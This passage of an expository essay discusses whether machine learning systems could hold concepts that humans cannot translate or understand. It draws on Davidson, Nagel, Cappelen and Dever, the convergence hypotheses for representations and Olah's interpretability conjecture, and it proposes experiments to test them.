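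If the shorthand is only a habit, a small extra reward should remove it with little loss in performance, as DeepSeek's did with the mixture of languages. If models need the shorthand for their best answers, forcing them to write plainly would make them noticeably worse, especially on the hardest problems.

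## Whether a machine's concepts could be impossible to translate

Nobody can yet read the strangest passages that reasoning models write, but we can't conclude from this that nobody ever could. Philosophers debated similar questions long before these models existed, mostly about foreign languages, scientific revolutions and imaginary aliens. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we cannot make sense of a completely untranslatable way of thinking.

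### Davidson's argument, step by step

A conceptual scheme, in the sense Davidson attacked, is a system of categories that gives form to experience. His argument against a scheme wholly different from ours goes roughly like this:

1. To have a conceptual scheme is to have a language. Two languages express the same scheme if people can translate one into the other.
2. A scheme wholly different from ours would therefore need a language of which we could translate no significant part.
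3. To recognise it as a language without translating it, we would need some other test. Philosophers have suggested that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
4. Organising requires separate things to organise. If we can tell which things a language sorts, we already divide the world much as its speakers do, so their language is much like ours.
5. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. Asking whether a language fits the evidence therefore means asking whether the sentences its speakers accept are largely true.
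6. We do not understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translating them.
7. The test for a wholly different scheme, "largely true but not translatable", is therefore no use to us.

Davidson illustrates step 4 with a closet. Anyone can organise the shoes and shirts in it but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and not the things inside.

Step 6 is the most doubtful. It relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into English. Davidson took this requirement to express our best intuition about truth, and saw little hope for a test that separates truth from translation. But the requirement applies to a theory of truth for a language we can translate. It shows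 that we could not state in English what would make sentences in an untranslatable language true, but not that those sentences could not be true.

Davidson also considered a chain of translations in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. Plutonian would then seem to be a language that we know is meaningful but cannot understand. Davidson replied that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they told us so, we might wonder whether we had translated them correctly. The same doubt arises when researchers ask one language model to explain another's features. If the explanation makes no sense to anyone, the features may be beyond our understanding, or the model may not be explaining anything.

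### One odd concept in a familiar setting

Davidson did accept that individual predicates in one language may match nothing in another. We can make sense of such a gap when it is local, because we understand the rest of what the speakers say and agree with them about which objects they are discussing.

All the machine concepts in the earlier cases are local in this way. AlphaZero's features may be strange, but people know what the pieces are, which moves are legal and who won. Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it rules out at most a system whose every state is beyond interpretation, so a chess program could still have a single alien concept.

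Davidson raised a further problem for partial differences. Suppose a friend points at a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a handsome yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. If he can see the boat clearly, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us and isn't mistaken about the boat. We choose the reading that makes his beliefs sensible. Davidson calls this policy charity, and he thought nobody could begin to interpret a stranger without it, because we can learn what her words mean only by assuming that she is right about most things.

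The principle of charity leaves no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to the value of pieces than grandmasters do. It may have a different concept of value, or the same concept and a different opinion about when value matters. Davidson held that no general principle or evidence could force us to attribute a difference in thinking to beliefs rather than concepts. He concluded that we cannot intelligibly say either that two groups have different conceptual schemes or that everyone shares one.

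Critics have questioned the link between languages and schemes. Davidson claimed that there are no alternative schemes because there are no untranslatable languages. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that he equivocated, and uses his own work to construct counterexamples to the claim. The link is weaker still for machines. A direction in a protein model is not a word in anyone's language, so someone who believes in alien concepts can deny that step 1 applies to it, but they then need another reason to call the direction a concept.

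### Nagel and the limits of our minds

Davidson's argument concerns what we could recognise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the world need not be limited to what we could recognise. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Terence Edward, 2009) reconstructs and criticises Nagel's reasoning.

Nagel argued against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. The thesis allows for things that a person can't yet conceive but could learn to. For example, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about snow falling today, but she could learn to. The thesis excludes only things that nobody with a mind like ours could ever conceive, whatever they were taught. Nagel considered it a form of idealism because it makes what exists depend on what human minds can conceive.

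He asks us to consider people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. They will never understand some truths, including much of mathematics, because they cannot acquire the concepts. He then asks us to imagine beings as far above us as we are above these people. It seems arbitrary to insist that we could acquire every concept such beings could have. We can describe the truths we would miss only in general terms, as things that exist or are the case.

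Edward thinks this explains why Davidson's view is hard to believe but doesn't show where his argument fails. Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski. Edward compares Nagel's approach to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. The complaint is fair, but Nagel's example does show what goes wrong if step 6 confuses what is true with what we could state. The people in it could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that there was no mathematics beyond them, and they would be wrong.

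Edward also uses an example to distinguish expressing a truth from understanding it. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and show this on the board. The child still can't follow the explanation, and tests show that she will never be able to follow one like it, except in simple positions. She has every concept in the explanation, including "king", "move" and "checkmate", but she cannot put them together.

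Superior beings might therefore state truths that we could translate word for word and still never understand. Davidson can accept this because the truths would still be translatable, so Edward thinks Nagel was wrong to call Davidson an idealist. Such truths would be unsurveyable, meaning that we could not take them in as a whole, and the same could be true of the longest proofs and the largest lists of numbers.

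In both stories, somebody else understands what the limited person cannot, so adults can vouch for the mathematics and the players can vouch for the checkmate. When a machine has a concept that no person grasps, no person can vouch for it, though other machines might. Schut and colleagues used a test of this kind by keeping only the AlphaZero concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples. If many networks learned such a concept easily and no person could, the result would resemble Nagel's case.

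### Success as evidence of content

Davidson thought we could not tell that a foreign conceptual scheme had any content without translating it. A network's success at a task might seem to be evidence that its concepts have content, even if we cannot translate them.

Suppose a fisherman finds his grandfather's diary, which marks each day with a circle or a cross. He checks the harbour records and finds that the boats usually came back full on days with a circle and nearly empty on days with a cross. He can conclude that the marks carry information, and he can even find days when a circle was misleading. But he cannot tell whether his grandfather was recording the tide, the wind or something a neighbour had told him.

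Researchers can remove a feature they cannot name, or implant it in other inputs, and learn as much about it as about a feature they can name. They can therefore distinguish correct from incorrect uses of the feature before they can say what it means, which goes further than Davidson's argument seems to allow.

However, the fisherman could read the harbour records. Biologists can likewise check AlphaFold only because they understand its output as the positions of atoms. A system's success is evidence about an untranslated part of it when people can already interpret its inputs and outputs. If nobody could interpret any of them, nobody could tell whether the system had succeeded.

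A model's success also doesn't show what its features represent. A model can predict the same orbit using either an ellipse or a force. Urania designed excellent gravitational-wave detectors without, as far as anyone can tell, any concept of how they worked. To establish that a feature represents a concept alien to people, researchers would need to know enough about it to rule out every human concept that would produce the same results.

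### Cappelen and Dever on alien content

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have content that is impossible to translate. They use "content" to mean what a system's outputs or internal states are about.

In one thought experiment, people in a community have started to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and finds a crucial factor, which it detects in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which people could name. But it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" in a way that no expression in our language matches, however complex.

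People would still know that the system was sorting things by whether they had the factor. They could study examples, or look for a similar concept of their own. In Cappelen and Dever's other example, people would lack even this much understanding. A system that makes maps gradually redesigns its own methods. It stops using familiar geometry, mixes distances in space with distances in time and politics, and makes the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually, people might not recognise the result as a map.

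A system that writes English could also have alien content. If it prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a reason to think the sentence means what it would if a bank manager wrote it.

Cappelen and Dever give two replies to Davidson. First, we might recognise that something was sorting objects intelligently even if none of our categories matched its own. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation works by attributing beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither. To recognise the sorting, we would have to identify the objects, so the first reply describes the kind of local failure that Davidson already accepted. The second reply is more damaging because his method might fail to produce a translation only because it is the wrong method for machines, and that failure would not be evidence that their states lack content.

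Theories in metasemantics, the study of what makes words mean what they do, may be true of people but not of machines. On H. P. Grice's theory, an utterance gets its meaning from what the speaker intends to communicate. On Saul Kripke's, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever point out that such theories depend on facts about people that could have been different. If we paid no attention to the history of a name, Kripke's theory would not be true of our names. A network may have no intentions, and may never have joined our practice of passing names on. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what an early language model such as GPT-3 means by "snow is white" could even depend on how an archive called Common Crawl collected the web pages in the model's training data.

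If anything could give a system content, though, the idea would be empty. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks have their own kind of meaning, which depends on where their quartz crystals are. They explain the mistake by comparing it to one about recessions. A society without money or banks could still have a recession if people bartered much less than before, but a recession could not consist of everyone needing a haircut, because that has nothing to do with what a recession is.

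They also propose asking why people attribute content at all. People do so partly to judge whether actions and changes of mind are reasonable. Suppose engineers build a system to guide the economy, and it produces states that correspond to probabilities over strategies in games that no person plays. If treating those probabilities as the content of the states is the best way to make sense of how well the system guides the economy, that is a reason to think the states have that content. There is no comparable reason in the case of the quartz crystals.

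This gives researchers a way to recognise content in a machine that has no beliefs. It works best for systems that people built for a purpose they can state, which includes most of the systems in this debate. But researchers can more easily use it to justify saying that a state has some content than to identify that content, which was also the fisherman's difficulty.

People and machines might communicate well enough even if the machine's content is alien. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who treats one as the other will rarely go wrong. Cappelen and Dever call such substitutions bridging. People could also adopt a machine's concept by inventing a word for it, such as "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash. Someone who knows only that definition has gained little more than she would by quoting the machine. To use the word with the machine's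 meaning, she would have to stand in the same relation that gives the machine's state that meaning, and nobody yet knows what that relation is.

The examples are less convincing for real networks, because a long enough formula in ordinary arithmetic can specify exactly when a feature is active. In that sense, our language does contain a complex expression that matches the mysterious factor. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a formula specifies which things the concept covers but does not explain what the concept is, just as a list of the days with circles would not explain the diary. That may be right, but then the problem is that people do not understand the formula, which puts them in the position of Edward's child at the chessboard.

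### Whether good models converge

These arguments concern what is possible. Researchers have also looked for reasons to think that successful systems will usually learn concepts people can understand.

If John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, most of a network's concepts should be ones that people already have. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but the number of molecules and the temperature are enough to predict how hard the air pushes on the walls of a sealed jar. According to Wentworth, a small summary of one part of the world is usually enough to predict its effects on distant parts, so many different kinds of mind should learn roughly the same summaries. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.

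What a system has to predict determines how much of the world it can summarise in this way. The Othello models of Vafa and colleagues grouped boards that allowed the same next moves, because their training required nothing more. Machines could also share concepts with one another that people don't have. For example, networks of different designs pick up many of the same faint patterns in photographs, which people do not see. Wentworth could therefore be right that different minds converge but wrong in his claim about human concepts.

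Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing systems that learned about the same part of the world from different data and for different purposes, preferably without text or labels from people. Finding the same features in all of them would support the hypothesis, provided people could learn those features. If the systems predicted equally well but nobody could convert one system's features into another's, that would be evidence against it.

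Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related proposal in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when some of the networks process pictures and others process text.

### Counting shared neighbours

One way to compare two networks is to ask whether they place the same things close together. Researchers give a picture of each thing to an image network and a caption to a language network. For each item, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in each set of representations and calculate

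similarity = average over items of ( neighbours that both networks share / *k* )

Suppose there are five items, *k* is 1, and each network's representation is a single number. (A real network would use hundreds.)

| Item | Image network | Nearest neighbour | Language network | Nearest neighbour | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 1 | Cat | 5 | Horse | No |
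| Horse | 3 | Dog | 6 | Dog | Yes |
| Car | 10 | Bus | 7.5 | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | 12 | Car | 8 | Car | Yes |

Four of the five items have the same neighbour in both networks, so the similarity is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would agree by chance a quarter of the time, because each item has four possible neighbours. For *n* items and *k* neighbours each, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for 1,000 items and ten neighbours.

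The distances in the example agree much less closely. In the image network, the horse is seven times as far from the car as the cat is from the dog, but in the language network the horse is closer to the car than the cat is to the dog.

Huh and colleagues reported that networks converge, both in which items they represent as close together and on measures that compare whole sets of representations at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found two faults in such comparisons that make larger networks look more alike than they are.

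One fault comes from a network's width, the number of units in a layer. With many units and few examples, some units in one network will match units in the other by chance. On a common measure of overall similarity, two unrelated networks score roughly the number of units divided by the number of examples, when this ratio is small. With 1,000 examples, the score is about 0.01 for layers of 10 units and 0.1 for layers of 100. The number of neighbours *k* does not depend on the network's size, so the neighbour measure largely avoids this problem.

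The other fault is that the reported score tends to rise with the networks' depth, even if they have nothing in common. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each require 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each require 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that the picture of a cat might go with the caption for a bus. Any similarity left after shuffling must be accidental. They repeated this many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffling normally produced. Where a comparison used the highest score over all the layers, they also took the highest score from each shuffle. Earlier corrections, including one by Chun and colleagues in 2025, had worked only for particular measures.

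After the correction, most of the convergence on measures of overall similarity disappeared. Image and language networks still matched significantly in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on the relations between close neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these results are hard to compare because the measures differ in two ways. The measure of neighbours covers small regions and ignores exact distances, while the measures of overall similarity cover everything and depend on distances. Either difference might explain agreement on one and not the other. The paper therefore examines both relations and distances, at both scales. Its subtitle gives the answer as "structure over geometry".

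The narrower hypothesis would be better supported if corrected agreement about neighbours kept rising as models improved, including among networks trained on data that no person had selected or described. If agreement levelled off or fell, or appeared only among models trained on similar human material, it would be weak evidence about the world's natural categories.

### Same neighbours, different concepts

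Even if two networks gave every item the same neighbours, that would not show that they share concepts. One greengrocer might arrange her stall by price and another by season, and both could put the raspberries next to the strawberries. Their arrangements would differ only when something changed, such as when cheap imported raspberries arrived in December. In an extreme case, a network that sorts by "green" and one that sorts by "grue" would place every emerald examined before 2040 in the same region.

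The pendulum variables *u* and *v* are a numerical example of the same thing. Plotting *u* and *v* instead of angle and velocity rotates, reflects and enlarges the plot. Every point keeps the same neighbours, so the similarity is 1, although a physicist would not recognise either *u* or *v* at first. This example is also encouraging, because the matching arrangement made the conversion easy. Lu and colleagues likewise found that representations from one protein model could partly replace another's after a simple conversion.

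But these studies compare networks only with each other. Two networks could share an alien concept as easily as a familiar one, so converting one network's representations into another's may not make them understandable to people. Averages can also hide exceptions. If two networks agree about 95% of their neighbours, the features people cannot understand might be responsible for the rest. Similarity measures also describe where representations lie, not which of their properties the network uses. Convergence gives researchers reason to hope that an explanation of one network will help with others, but it is weak evidence about whether people can understand any of them.

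### Olah's conjecture about stronger models

If neural networks converge on concepts better than ours, they could become harder to understand as they become more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture of this kind by Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks. Evan Hubinger stresses that the account is his interpretation and may not be exactly what Olah believes.

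On this view, very simple models are easy to understand because they have so few numbers that anyone can read them. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes. As models improve, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached about human ability. He thought models beyond that level would use concepts that were still crisp but "now quite alien".

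He was optimistic about models up to that point, and thought that with enough work, researchers could turn a network into code that people could understand, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Hubinger doubted that people's understanding has to decline once models exceed human ability. He thought the curve might decline only because it assumes a person working without help, and that someone helped by AI systems might continue to understand stronger models.

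AlphaZero provides a little evidence for Olah's prediction. As it grew stronger, its match with Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell. But this is one concept, and Stockfish's formula is only one way to describe threats. The later AlphaZero may have represented threats in a better way that players could learn. So far, the Riemann proof suggests the opposite, since the ideas mathematicians have recovered from it are ones they already had.

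A better test could use saved versions of AlphaZero, whose play ranges from random to far better than any person's. Researchers would extract the features that most affect each version's play, then give people a fixed amount of time and help to learn them, without telling them which version each feature came from. If Olah's conjecture is right, the share of features people can learn will rise until the program plays about as well as the best people, and then fall. If the share stayed level or kept rising, the conjecture would be wrong for chess. The researchers would also have to check that their method found features equally well in every version, because a method that failed on stronger networks would also produce a fall. Repeating the lessons with AI tutors would test Hubinger's suggestion.

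### The conjecture that alien concepts are few

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that there are few or no important alien concepts. In the strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people with enough time could understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and in the weak form, most of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what an argument for the principle might look like. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds are similar, and any mind in a certain "explanatory complexity class" can understand any other mind in the same class. The paper leaves the definition of such a class to later work. Until someone defines one, a defender of the principle could answer any counterexample by saying that the machine belongs to a higher class.

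The comparison with computers also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that people can carry out a calculation without understanding it. A person with enough paper and several lifetimes could work through a network's calculations by hand, get the right answer, and might understand the network no better. Similarly, Edward's child could copy the four moves to checkmate without seeing why they worked. A proof that people can simulate any network would show only that they can follow every step, which hardly anyone disputes.

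Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that researchers might measure how much of a model people understand by the share of variation that explanations account for. Experiments on Claude's J-space show why this measure could mislead. The J-space is a small part of the model's activity but was vital for multi-step problems, so an explanation could cover all the rest and still miss it.

A more convincing test would be to replace parts of a model with programs that people had written from their understanding of what those parts did. If the model then did almost as well on its hardest tasks, and the people could predict its answers in new situations, the weak form of the principle would be true of that model. Similar results for many capable models would support the principle in general. Nanda and colleagues came close to doing this for the network that adds on a clock face, but no one has done it for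 a large language model.

Refuting the conjecture is harder, because someone can always propose another explanation. A mathematical proof that a concept has no short description would help, but Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any fixed set of reliable axioms, there is a length L such that the axioms can never prove that a particular string of symbols requires a program longer than L to produce it, although nearly all very long strings do. Researchers may therefore be unable to prove that a particular feature has no short description, even when it has none. They could still prove something weaker, such as that no short combination of existing chess terms matches it.

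Without a proof, the strongest evidence would come from an experiment like Nagel's case. Researchers would need a feature that clearly affects what a network does and that other networks learn quickly from examples and apply to new cases. They would then have to teach it to many capable people over months or years, with the best explanations and tools available. If people learned ordinary features of similar difficulty from the same lessons but made no progress on this one, it would be reasonable to call it "effectively untranslatable", at least for those people and tools. Schut and colleagues came closest to such an experiment with their lessons for grandmasters, but on a far smaller scale.
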